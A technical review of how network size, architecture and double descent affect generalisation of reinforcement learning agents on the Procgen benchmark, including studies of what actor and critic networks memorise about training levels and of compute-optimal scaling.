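The deeper network's advantage could come from its extra layers or from its smaller fully connected layer. The larger filters, by contrast, add many parameters without shrinking the fully connected layer, and they do not help.

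Detail mattered most in games with small or distant objects. Scores rose sharply in StarPilot and DodgeBall, where the agent has to track small moving objects, and also in Maze and Heist. Keshari's agents could not beat random play on new levels of Heist. Scores in CoinRun, Chaser and Jumper changed little.

The researchers also measured the share of pixels in StarPilot images that strongly influenced the choice of action. For Impoola-CNN, this share fell from about 28% at 64 pixels to 18% at 112, and the remaining pixels were mostly on the agent's ship, nearby enemies and projectiles. For IMPALA-CNN, the share on new levels barely changed. This could mean that Impoola-CNN relies less on irrelevant backgrounds, the problem that Song and colleagues studied, but the evidence comes from a single game and depends on the threshold the researchers chose for strong influence.

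IMPALA-CNN's difficulty with larger images was partly specific to the easy setting. On hard levels, both designs scored clearly higher at 96 pixels than at 64, although IMPALA-CNN still had the wider gap. With an unlimited supply of easy levels, higher resolution helped less, and Impoola-CNN again did better on average. Impoola-CNN therefore seems to use the extra detail better as well as memorise less.

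### Several frames, 3D filters and more channels

*Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (Jesson and Jiang, 2024) reports one of the largest improvements credited to scale. The work started from VSOP, an actor-critic method introduced in *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023). VSOP updates the policy only on actions that turned out better than expected. It also randomly switches off units in the network, so the agent in effect plays with slightly different policies and explores more.

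Jesson and Jiang first stacked the last eight frames, because a single frame does not show which way an object is moving. Their agent, VSOP-3D, processes the stack with 3D convolutions, which slide their filters through time as well as across the picture and so can recognise the same movement whenever it occurs in the stack. An ordinary convolutional layer would treat the frames as extra channels of one picture and combine them all at once. For VSOP-3D+, they doubled the number of frames and channels, then changed the training settings to fit the larger network into memory.

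| Agent | Frames | Width | Learning rate | Batch size | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSOP | 1 | ×1 | 0.00045 | 2,048 | 3 |
| VSOP-3D | 8 | ×1 | 0.00045 | 2,048 | 3 |
| VSOP-3D+ | 16 | ×2 | 0.0002 | 512 | 1 |
| PPO-3D | 8 | ×1 | 0.0005 | 2,048 | 3 |

The agents trained on 200 easy levels and were tested on new ones. The optimality gap, which is the average amount by which normalised test scores fall short of 1, fell from 0.58 for VSOP to 0.36 for VSOP-3D+. It is unrelated to the gap between training and test scores. The mean test score rose from 0.42 to 0.64, and the interquartile mean from 0.43 to 0.70. VSOP-3D was significantly better than VSOP, and VSOP-3D+ was significantly better than VSOP-3D. The exceptions were Jumper and Caveflyer, where the new agents did about as well as VSOP, and Plunder, where they did worse.

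Only the second step added channels, so width cannot explain the whole fall of 0.22. How much width contributed to that step is unknown, because the number of frames, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes also changed. Jesson and Jiang acknowledge that they lacked the computing power to test frames and channels separately. They report only test scores, so the experiment does not show whether the larger network memorised more or less.

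Jesson and Jiang also gave PPO the eight frames and 3D filters, but its scores did not improve as VSOP's had, and in some games they fell. The researchers suggest that PPO explores too little to collect the varied experience a larger network needs, and that a large network tends to memorise repetitive data. This agent, PPO-3D, is a weak test of that explanation because it had the standard number of channels. In the original Procgen study, PPO agents did benefit from more channels.

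The interquartile means of 0.70 for VSOP-3D+ and 0.674 for Impoola-CNN are not directly comparable. According to Keshari's audit, the VSOP-3D code reports running averages from training, while Impoola's code tests the agent separately.

### Width once the design is fixed

A small, better-designed network can beat a much larger one on new levels. At double width and with 64-pixel images, Impoola-CNN has 409,000 parameters and scored about 0.57, calculated from Trumpp and colleagues' report that the design's best score was about 18% higher. IMPALA-CNN's best score was 0.527, from a network that had about 4.8 million parameters, nearly twelve times as many, and the advantage of higher-resolution images.

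Width still helps within each design. IMPALA-CNN's best score came mostly from its ×4 width, with resolution adding little. On hard levels, increasing width from ×2 to ×3 raised scores further for both designs. The effect of width alone on Impoola-CNN is less certain, because its 18% improvement came from both doubling the width and raising the resolution from 64 to 112 pixels. Width probably accounts for only part of that improvement.

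The learning rate is another complication because it changed with network width. *Impoola* tuned the rate for double-width networks and then raised it in proportion to width, so a ×4 network used twice the learning rate of a ×2 network. Trumpp and colleagues used the same rule. Cobbe and colleagues had instead lowered the rate as their networks grew. Wider networks did better under both rules, so the benefit is unlikely to come from one choice of learning rate.

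## Width sweeps and double descent

The Procgen studies compared only a few widths of each design, and the wider networks usually did better on new levels. With so few widths, they could easily have missed a narrow range of sizes at which performance drops. Double descent in supervised learning is a reason to look for such a range. In this pattern, test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak, and then falls again. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* describes it in convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers (the usual design for language models) trained without early stopping or regularisation. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model is just large enough to fit its training data.

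The name "double descent" dates from 2019, but Wilson traces the curve back to work published in 1989. The curve can distort a comparison of two network sizes. Increasing size appears to hurt if the larger network is at the peak in test error, and appears to help more than it does if the smaller one is.

### Why the peak appears in a linear model

A linear model predicts y as a weighted sum of features. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, and the model has to learn two weights from two data points:

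| x₁ | x₂ | True y | Measured y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The second measurement is off by 0.1. The only weights that fit both measurements exactly are w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, but the true weights are both 1. The two points are so similar that this small error moves each weight by 1. At a new point with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the true answer is 0, but the model predicts −2.

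If we add a third feature that is unrelated to y and equals 1 at the first point and −1 at the second, infinitely many sets of three weights fit the measurements exactly. The set with the smallest sum of squared weights is about 1.00, 1.05 and −0.05. The third feature differs greatly between the two points, so a small weight on it accounts for nearly all of the measurement error. If the third feature is 1 at the new point, the model now predicts −0.10. This is much closer to the true value than the two-feature model's prediction, though both models fit the same faulty measurement.

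*Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) traces this instability to the smallest singular value of the data matrix. Fitting can magnify a measurement error by at most one divided by this value. In the example, the extra feature raises the value from 0.05 to 1.4, so the maximum magnification falls from about 20 to 0.7.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the whole curve for a case in which y depends on D features plus noise. The model uses p of the features, chosen at random, and learns from n data points. With a total signal strength of 1 and a noise variance of σ², the expected squared error for p ≤ n − 2 is

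E = (1 − p/D + σ²) × (1 + p/(n − p − 1))

The first factor is the part of y that the model can't explain, and it shrinks as the model gains features. The second factor is the instability, which grows without limit as p approaches n. For p ≥ n + 2, the model takes the exact fit with the smallest weights, and the expected error is

E = 1 − (n/D) × (2 − (D − n − 1)/(p − n − 1)) + σ² × (1 + n/(p − n − 1))

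With D = 100, n = 40 and σ² = 0.04, the formulas give these errors:

| Features used | Expected error on new data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.26 |
| 30 | 3.21 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

From 39 to 41 features, the expected error is infinite. The curve has no first descent because each feature is too weak to offset the instability it adds, and the model needs more than 70 features to beat a constant prediction of zero. More data can also raise the error by moving the threshold. With 58 features, increasing the data from 40 points to 60 raises the expected error from 1.7 to 27.

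A second descent does not guarantee that the largest model is best. Belkin and colleagues also considered a model that adds the most useful features first. If the squared weight of the j-th feature is proportional to 1/j², their formula gives an error of about 0.12 with the ten best features and 0.67 with all 100. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better. Regularisation can also remove the peak, and Belkin and colleagues cite a proof that an optimally chosen penalty on large weights eliminates double descent in linear regression.

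### An objection to counting parameters

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that some double-descent curves combine two ways of enlarging a model. They re-examined well-known examples from outside deep learning. In one, the experimenters gave a decision tree more leaves until it could grow no further, then averaged more and more full-sized trees. Test error fell as they averaged more trees, whatever the size of each tree. The peak therefore appeared where the experimenters switched methods, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

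The switch is less obvious in linear regression. Once there are more features than the n training examples, the data still determine only n independent combinations of weights, so additional features improve the combinations available without increasing how many the model fits. When Curth and colleagues replaced the parameter count with a measure of how many parameters a model effectively uses on new data, the double-descent curves became ordinary U shapes.

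The objection concerns how to explain the curve. Adding features to the linear model still takes it through a region where it generalises poorly. But the objection weakens the idea that the peak must lie where the number of parameters equals the number of data points, which is important for neural networks, whose weights have overlapping effects. Wilson describes a ResNet-18 experiment in which, as the network grew wider, the number of directions in weight space that the data determined rose until the network fitted the training images, then fell.

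Theory cannot yet predict where the peak should be in a deep network. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), researchers have characterised double descent rigorously in linear and random-feature models but still lack a complete account for non-linear deep networks. Experiments do not always show the full curve. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) varied the width of a simple network from 2 to 10,000 units on handwritten digits and found only the part where test error falls steadily with width once training error is negligible.

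### Double descent in value prediction

Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues (2023), in *On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features*, found a similar peak when a model learns only the value function V(s) of a fixed policy.

Their measure of error comes from a consistency condition. The value of a state should equal the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose a model predicts 5 for one state and 4 for the next, the reward between them is 1, and the discount factor is 0.95. The right-hand side is 1 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.8, so the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. Averaging over all states gives the true Bellman error:

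true error = Σ d(s) × [r̄(s) + γ × E[V(s′)] − V(s)]²

Here d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, r̄(s) is the expected reward, and s′ is the next state. The empirical Bellman error averages the same kind of squared difference over only the recorded transitions, so it acts as a training error. The true error also covers states missing from the data.

The model is a network with one hidden layer of N units. The hidden weights are random and never change, so each unit supplies one random feature of the state, and training sets only the N output weights, θ. Least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD) solves for those weights directly:

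θ = [F(F − γF′)ᵀ + λI]⁻¹ F r

F holds the features of each recorded state, F′ holds the features of the next state, r holds the rewards, and λ sets the strength of an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. With γ = 0, this becomes ordinary regression on the rewards.

The ratio that matters is N/m, where m is the number of distinct states the policy has visited. Repeat visits to a state produce the same features, so they don't add to the number of states the features must distinguish. When N reaches m, the model has just enough features to assign any value to each visited state. Unless λ is large enough, the matrix inside the brackets is then close to having no inverse, and small quirks in the data can produce huge weights, as in the two-point example.

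One experiment used Taxi, a small game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. The policy could reach 356 states, and 5,000 recorded transitions covered 310 of them. Brellmann and colleagues averaged the results over 30 sets of random features. With almost no penalty, the true error peaked near N = 310 and fell again in larger models. The empirical error was already near its minimum at N = 310 and stayed almost flat, so the peak was not visible in the training data. The error in the predicted values also peaked there, so the effect is not limited to the Bellman measure.

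Two changes removed the peak:

- A stronger L2 penalty made it shrink and then disappear. The penalty had less influence in models far above the threshold.
- Visiting every state also removed it. In an artificial environment with 500 states, the peak shrank as coverage rose from 86% to 99.8%, and it was gone at 100%.

The discount factor made little difference, although it determines how strongly predictions depend on one another. As in regression, the peak therefore seems to come from unstable weights that cause errors on inputs missing from the data.

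In *On the role of overparameterization in off-policy Temporal Difference learning*, Thomas (2022) studied linear value prediction with data from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Brellmann and colleagues report that Thomas also found a peak in the Bellman error, in a more restricted kind of environment.

### From unvisited states to new levels

The LSTD result relies on strong assumptions. The policy is fixed and generates its own data, and the hidden features are random and not trained. The formulas hold in a limit where the number of features, the number of visited states and the length of each state's description all grow in proportion, but they also closely matched experiments with only a few hundred states. The fixed features are a bigger departure from practice than the limit, because deep networks learn their features. Brellmann and colleagues leave deeper networks, Q-learning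 and data from other policies to future work.

These experiments also differ from tests on new levels. An unvisited state in Taxi has the same map and rules as the states in the data, whereas a new Procgen level has its own layout. A wrong value harms an agent only if it leads to a worse action, and in these experiments the predictions never affect the policy.

It is also unclear which size of Procgen network would sit at the peak. If all 622,000 parameters of the standard IMPALA-CNN count, the ratio of parameters to distinct visited states would reach one when an agent trained on 500 levels had visited 1,244 states per level. But in the LSTD theory only the features that feed the output count, and IMPALA-CNN has 256 of those, which would put the ratio far below one. The number of visited states also changes during training, and an agent that plays better sees more of each level, so a network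 could cross the threshold without changing size.

### A drop near one width

The most direct evidence about policies comes from Berg's Purdue University master's thesis, *Increasing Policy Network Size Does not Guarantee Better Performance*. Berg trained policy networks of different widths and measured their training and test returns. Performance mostly rose with width or stayed close to optimal, but around one width the variance of the test return peaked and both training and test returns dropped. In another setting, performance rose with width up to a point and then declined.

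Berg suggests that the results fit double descent, with some differences. The peak in variance fits, because unstable solutions should differ greatly from run to run. The drop in training return doesn't fit, because in supervised double descent training error keeps falling through the threshold and only test error rises. If training and test returns drop by the same amount, the network has learned less.

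The LSTD result suggests one way to connect the two. A critic near its threshold could predict badly for states it has not yet visited, and an actor that learns from those predictions would do worse even on its training levels. This is speculative, since Brellmann and colleagues kept the policy fixed. A learning rate poorly suited to some widths could also lower both returns.

The setting in which performance rose and then fell is also ambiguous. This pattern fits the classical view of overfitting, but it would also appear if the widest networks were harder to train. Berg's results are good evidence that return does not always rise smoothly with width, but weaker evidence that double descent is the reason.

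### Wider networks on four Gym tasks

*In Support of Over-Parametrization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Neal and Mitliagkas, 2019) tested whether the benefit of width seen in supervised learning also appears in reinforcement learning. The study widened both the value and policy networks beyond their usual sizes on four tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of environments. The results supported the idea that wider networks do better.

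The experiment had no separate test levels, so the wider agents may simply have learned the tasks faster.

Neal and Mitliagkas also warn that using the same training settings for every width can confound the comparison. The usual settings were presumably chosen for the usual widths, which would tend to handicap wider networks, so if wider networks still improve, the result is fairly convincing. The problem is more serious when looking for a range of widths where performance drops. If the best learning rate changes with width, a fixed rate can create a dip that tuned networks would not show, or hide a real one.

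### Policy entropy on FrozenLake

*On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli, 2025) reports preliminary evidence of double descent during training. OpenAI had found that test error in supervised learning can rise and then fall again as training continues, even in a network of fixed size. Veselý and colleagues trained an actor-critic agent on FrozenLake, in which a character must cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. They compared five networks with one to three hidden layers of 64 or 128 units and ran each 15 times.

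Their measure was policy entropy, which describes how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H = −Σ π(a|s) × ln π(a|s)

For four equally likely actions, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If one action has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, it is about 0.17. In the two smallest networks, entropy fell to almost zero within 2,000 episodes. In the largest, with three layers of 128 units, it stayed higher and more variable for much longer. In the network with three layers of 64 units, it fell, rose again around episode 3,500, and then continued to fall.

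Veselý and colleagues interpret the delayed fall in the larger networks' entropy as a second descent, in which implicit regularisation leads the policy to a simpler solution that generalises better. But entropy measures how decisive a policy is, not how well it plays. A policy that always walks into the same hole has zero entropy. Veselý and colleagues themselves take an early fall to near-zero entropy in the small networks as a sign that the policy has settled on a local optimum. Only a test score could justify treating low entropy as failure in those networks but as good generalisation in the larger ones.

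Veselý and colleagues had reason to avoid the usual training loss, because the error in an agent's value predictions can rise as the agent improves and reaches states it has not seen before. Return on unseen maps does not have this problem. The team names measuring it on procedurally generated games as their next step, so their claim about generalisation remains untested.

The choice of networks also makes a peak across sizes unlikely. FrozenLake's standard maps have 16 or 64 squares, and even the smallest of the five networks has several hundred weights. If the ratio from the LSTD analysis applies, all five are at or beyond the threshold.

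### What a decisive width sweep would need

No experiment so far has everything needed to show whether agents perform badly on new levels at some range of widths. Such an experiment would need a finite set of training levels, separate test levels, and a third set for tuning, so that the test levels do not affect the choice of learning rate at each width.

The widths should cover a large range in small steps. A large range is practical: *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) varied the parameter count of IMPALA networks from 1/64 to 8 times the default on three Procgen games. The width experiments in *Impoola* are closer to this design in other respects, with separate learning curves for training and new levels. However, they stop at four times the standard width, use only five seeds, and set the learning rate by a fixed rule.

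Many seeds are needed because the clearest sign of the threshold may be a rise in variance. If returns are roughly normally distributed, an estimate of their standard deviation has an uncertainty of about 50% with three runs and about 16% with 20. Testing twelve widths at five learning rates, with three seeds per combination, and then running 20 seeds at the best rate for each width would take 420 runs for one game and one set of training levels.

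Repeating the sweep with more training levels would help explain a dip in an agent's test score. In the linear model, the peak in test error moves to a larger size as the data grow. If the agent's dip also moved to larger widths, double descent would be a good explanation. If it stayed at the same width, that would point towards poor settings or a network that is hard to train. Running both sweeps with and without a penalty on large weights would be a further check, because the penalty should flatten a peak caused by unstable weights.

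Training scores would help locate the failure. A drop in test score alone suggests that the policy has fitted its training levels in an unstable way, while a drop in both scores, as in Berg's experiments, suggests a problem with learning. For agents with a critic, the experimenter could also measure the critic's errors on transitions held out of training. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) tracks training and validation errors for critics of several widths. If the critic's validation error rose at the same width where the agent's return dropped, that would support the idea that unstable value predictions had harmed the policy.

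## What actor and critic networks store about training levels

Researchers have looked for memorised details in trained networks by measuring how well a network's internal activity identifies the training level. These measurements suggest that critics store more about individual levels than actors do. This matters for the question of size because most studies enlarge a single network that serves as both actor and critic.

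### Measuring level information

Suppose an agent plays 200 training levels equally often. A random guess at the current level is right 0.5% of the time, and identifying the level takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits of information. If the activity in one layer narrows the choice to ten equally likely levels, identifying the level takes another log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The layer therefore carries about 4.3 bits about the level, and the best guess from its activity is right 10% of the time.

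This quantity is the mutual information between the level L and the layer's activity Z:

I(L; Z) = H(L) − H(L | Z)

H(L) is the uncertainty about the level before seeing the activity, and H(L | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, estimate it with a classifier. They record the activity in the last layer that the actor and critic share, train a linear classifier to guess the level from it, and test the classifier on fresh episodes from the same levels. The estimate is

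I(L; Z) ≈ H(L) + average of log p(correct level | Z)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct level. If that probability is always one half, the average logarithm is −1 and the estimate is 6.6 bits. The estimate tends to be too low, because a linear classifier can miss information that a more complex one would find.

The policy computes its action probabilities from this layer alone, so they cannot contain more information about the level than the layer does. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* used this argument in 2023 to set an upper bound on the level information in a policy. The bound can be far above the true amount, since the policy may ignore much of what the layer contains.

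### Identifying Procgen levels

In *DRED*, Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps, with five seeds. A classifier picked the right level 49% of the time on average across the 16 games, compared with 0.5% by chance.

They also tried other ways of choosing which training level to play next. One, called value-loss prioritisation, favours levels where the critic's predictions have large errors. The table compares it with uniform random selection in five games.

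| Game | Classifier accuracy, uniform | Classifier accuracy, prioritised | Test score, uniform | Test score, prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 66.5% | 17.2% | 4.2 | 11.5 |
| Climber | 82.9% | 53.4% | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Heist | 77.8% | 83.1% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| CoinRun | 22.3% | 14.1% | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Leaper | 11.6% | 10.2% | 4.5 | 7.1 |

BigFish fits the idea that recognising levels harms generalisation. Some of its levels have distinctive backgrounds, which a network can use to predict when and where fish will appear. In Leaper, however, the test score rose by more than half while the classifier's accuracy barely changed.

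Across all the games and sampling methods, level information had a correlation of 0.6 with the generalisation gap, but reducing it did not always improve test scores. One sampling method favoured levels that were hard for the classifier to identify. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to 19% and produced the smallest gaps, but it also had the worst test scores because the agents learned less during training.

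Networks that contain a lot of information about which level they are in can also play new levels well. The classifier was most accurate in Miner, at 92%, yet Keshari's Miner agents scored five times as much as random play on new levels. In Maze, accuracy stayed above 60% under every sampling method. The agent sees the whole maze, so a network that represents the layout well enough to plan a route will also contain enough information to identify the maze, even if it has memorised nothing. A useful control would be to train the same classifier on levels the agent had never played. If it were just as accurate, the information would come from perception rather than memory.

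*The Sandbox Environment for Generalizable Agent Research (SEGAR)* (2022) found no relationship between PPO's performance and the estimated mutual information between the agent's representation and the environment's underlying factors. Those factors differ from level identity, so the result does not contradict the Procgen correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that every such measure predicts generalisation.

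### Why a critic gains from recognising the level

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates the difference between actor and critic with two levels of Ninja, a platform game. The first frames show the same arrangement of character, bombs and platform on different backgrounds, and the best action in both is to move right. But a PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and it receives the reward of 10 only at the end.

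With a discount factor of 0.99, the first frame therefore has a value of about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one. With 0.999, the usual discount factor on Procgen, the values are closer, at 9.8 and 9.5. A critic that cannot tell the levels apart does best by predicting the average. A critic can reduce its error further by associating the black background with the short level and the blue one with the long level, but this association is useless on new levels and does not help the actor.

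The return expected in level i can be written as

Vᵢ(s) = V(s) + vᵢ(s)

V(s) is the average value over all levels where the agent could see the same thing, and vᵢ(s) is the part specific to level i. A critic can learn V(s) from general features, but it needs to identify the level to predict vᵢ(s). Garcin and colleagues also use this to explain value-loss prioritisation. Very accurate predictions on a training level suggest that the network has begun to recognise it, so playing that level less often limits overfitting.

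When the actor and critic share a network, features that the critic learns for this purpose are available to the actor as well. Simply separating the networks can cause another problem. Raileanu and Fergus cite an earlier Procgen experiment in which agents with separate networks learned far less, apparently because the policy's own training signal is too noisy to teach a network what to look for in an image. They therefore trained the separate actor to predict the advantage too, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour:

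A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The number of steps left in the level affects both terms on the right, so much of its influence cancels. Combined with an objective that discouraged the actor from encoding how far through the episode it was, this method achieved the best Procgen test results at the time.

### Separating the actor from the critic

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what the actor and critic each store when they are separate networks. They used all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels each, and four simulated robot tasks in which a distracting video plays over the image. They replaced the classifier with a method that estimates mutual information from distances between neighbouring data points.

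The table shows how four kinds of information changed in PPO on Procgen when separate networks replaced a shared one.

| What the network's activity helps identify | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| The training level | −20% | +35% |
| The future return from the current state | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

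The separate critic kept more information about the level and how the game unfolds, and the separate actor kept more about actions. However, the actor's level information did not drop with the other two algorithms in the study, phasic policy gradient (PPG) and DCPG. PPG regularly pauses ordinary policy training to teach the actor's network to predict returns. DCPG is a close variant with delayed targets for the critic. The next table shows the share of the level information in the observations that each network retained.

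| Algorithm | Shared network | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.2% | 52.3% | 88.4% |
| PPG | 70.0% | 75.5% | 81.6% |
| DCPG | 77.6% | 76.4% | 81.7% |

With all three algorithms, the critic retained more information about the training levels than the actor did, though the difference was much smaller when training also taught the actor about returns.

Separating the actor and critic networks raised PPO's scores on both training and new levels, which fits the idea that training the critic had been interfering with training the actor. Unlike the agents in the earlier experiment, these agents learned well without an advantage objective. Their training settings may have helped, since the actor trained for one pass over each batch of data and the critic for nine, whereas the shared network trained for three.

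However, an actor need not store less about its training levels to play better. PPG and DCPG improved on PPO even though their actors stored more. Adding advantage prediction to PPG cut the level information in its actor from 75.5% to 63.3% with no noticeable effect on performance. Garcin and colleagues suggest that an actor benefits from learning about returns when what it learns holds across levels. In their experiments, teaching PPG's actor about returns helped only when each batch of experience was large and varied.

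Some information about the level is also unavoidable. The researchers give the example of an assembly line where the agent accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. An ideal actor needs to represent only whether the current part is defective, but if some levels have more defective parts than others, this still gives some information about the level.

Actor and critic networks that share no weights still influence each other, because the actor learns from the critic's estimates and collects the data both train on. When the critic had an extra objective that made it represent differences in value more explicitly, the PPO actor's retained share of level information rose from 52.3% to 60.4%.

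### Level information and network size

The 2025 study also compared shared and separate PPO networks of about 0.6 to 4.8 million parameters. The separate design earned higher returns than a shared network with four times as many parameters, so its advantage did not come simply from having more parameters. Neither this study nor *DRED* measured level information at different network sizes, so level information has not been used to settle whether larger networks memorise more.

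The theory does not settle how widening a shared network affects generalisation either. A wider network has more room for details that identify levels, which could increase memorisation. It also has more room to represent what both the actor and the critic need, which could improve the policy even if the network stores more about each level. Measuring level information and test scores for the shared IMPALA networks of different widths would help distinguish these possibilities.

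### Why a finite set of levels rewards recognition

Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that training on a finite set of levels can reward the policy itself for recognising them, so the incentive does not come only from the critic. They treat each level as a fixed function from a sequence of actions to what happens next. Once the agent knows which level it is in, things that are random across the game as a whole, such as whether an enemy stands beyond the next platform, become certain.

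Their simplest example resembles a row of slot machines. Suppose there are ten machines. The first pays 1 with probability 0.6 and each of the others pays 1 with probability 0.3. The best general policy always plays the first and earns 0.6 per turn. Now suppose that training repeats a single level in which every outcome is fixed in advance. An agent that has memorised the outcomes can choose a machine that is about to pay. At least one will pay on any given turn with probability

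1 − 0.4 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.98

The memorising policy therefore earns 0.98 per turn in training. On a new level its choices are nearly arbitrary, and a random pick among the paying machines would earn only about 0.36. The policy that generalises best earns less than the memorising one on the training level, so maximising the training score pushes the agent towards memorisation.

Bertran and colleagues compare such policies to speed-running, in which a player who knows a level by heart takes jumps that would be reckless on a first attempt. A policy can recognise a level from its background or from its events, such as when only one training level has two enemies before the first platform. Hiding the background leaves the events as clues, and these are harder to remove because an agent that sees only part of the level may need to remember past events to play well.

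They also derived a bound on the expected size of the generalisation gap:

expected gap ≤ C × √(2 × I(S; π) / n)

C is the range of possible returns, n is the number of training levels, and I(S; π) is how much the trained policy reveals about which levels were in its training set S. The bound is tighter when the policy depends less on the particular levels it trained on.

*DRED* and the 2025 study apply the same formula to a different quantity, the information about which training level the agent is currently playing. With 200 levels, that quantity is at most ln 200, or about 5.3, so the formula would limit the gap to 23% of the range of returns. But a policy that stored a solution to every training level and failed everywhere else would have a gap of 100%. The formula therefore gives no guarantee for the classifier's measure, and the main reason to take that measure seriously is its observed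 correlation with the gap.

### An ensemble that outvotes memorised moves

Bertran and colleagues designed a remedy for speed-running and tested it on CoinRun. They divided 500 training levels into ten subsets and gave each subset its own policy and value output layers on top of a shared network. The agent chose actions from the average of the ten policies, both in training and on new levels. If a risky jump succeeds because of a quirk of one level, the nine policies that did not train on that level assign the jump little probability.

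All the agents used an IMPALA network with a memory component. The maximum score is 10.

| Method | Training levels | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 500 | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| Penalty on large weights | 500 | 9.56 | 7.49 |
| Penalty and masked parts of the image | 500 | 9.36 | 7.99 |
| Ensemble with penalty | 500 | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Basic agent with penalty | Unlimited | 9.14 | 9.05 |

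The ensemble's test score was 0.74 higher than with the penalty alone, which closed almost half the gap between the basic agent and the one with unlimited levels. Its lead over image masking was small relative to the reported uncertainty of about 0.2 on each score. Network size cannot explain the improvement, since the nine extra sets of output layers add fewer than 20,000 weights.

The timing of successful episodes supports the speed-running explanation. Episodes on the training levels lasted about 45 to 50 steps, and the agent trained on unlimited levels took on average 4.7 steps longer than the basic agent to reach the coin, while the ensemble took 2.7 steps longer. These differences varied widely between levels.

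When each subset's policy collected its own data, instead of the average policy collecting it, test scores were lower and the ten policies differed more from one another. With either way of collecting data, the weights for predicting value differed more between subsets than the policy weights did. This is further evidence that values are more specific to individual levels than good actions are.

### Enlarging one network at a time

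If critics store more about individual levels, enlarging the critic may have a different effect from enlarging the actor. The Procgen width experiments cannot test this because they widened a single network that served as both actor and critic. A wider network might have scored better because it predicted returns more accurately in training, represented actions better, or both.

Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, trained agents on simulated robot tasks and varied only the size of the actor. They kept the critics' two hidden layers at 256 units each and shrank the actor's from 256 units to 128, 32 or 8. The smallest actor had about 1% of the original's weights. As the actor shrank, returns fell and the critics overfitted more. The paper measured overfitting as the critic's prediction error on data from a separate agent, divided by its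 error on its own training data.

Small actors seem to have done worse mainly because they collected poorer data. A full-sized actor did worse when it trained on experience a smaller actor had collected, and the smallest actor generally improved when it trained on a full-sized actor's experience. Critics paired with small actors also underestimated returns, which can discourage exploration. These agents have two critics and normally use the lower prediction. Using the average or the higher prediction instead recovered much of the lost performance, so a lack of capacity to represent a good policy does not fully explain the loss. This fits earlier work, cited in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), in which actors much smaller than their critics still performed well.

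The experiment shows that a larger actor can reduce overfitting in the critic by collecting better data, but it had no held-out levels, so it does not show how the actor's size affects generalisation. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large critics needed changes to both their architecture and their training. An experiment to separate the effects of actor and critic size on generalisation would have to vary the two widths independently on a fixed set of levels, then repeat the comparison with all the agents learning from the same recorded experience.

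## Model size when levels never repeat

When an agent gets a new level in every episode, it can't benefit from recognising levels, and its training score also measures its performance on unseen levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that wider networks still learned faster on Procgen in this setting, so part of the benefit of size doesn't come from resisting memorisation. Scaling laws describe how that benefit depends on the available compute.

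### Scaling laws and compute-optimal size

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data or the computation spent on it. Most scaling laws are power laws. For a model with N parameters, the error might follow

error = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in N then multiplies the error by the same factor. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling DRL for Decision Making*, cite an exponent of b ≈ 0.076 for language models, which means that ten times as many parameters cut the error by 16%.

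Larger models also cost more to train. Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as single additions and multiplications, and the total is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of data. On a fixed budget, doubling the size therefore halves the data. A very small model cannot learn much from its data, and a very large one sees too little of it. The compute-optimal size is the size between these extremes that performs best, and it usually grows as a power of the compute C:

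best size ∝ C^x

With ten times the compute, the network should be about 3.2 times as large and trained on 3.2 times as much data if x = 0.5. If x = 0.8, it should be 6.3 times as large and trained on 1.6 times as much data.

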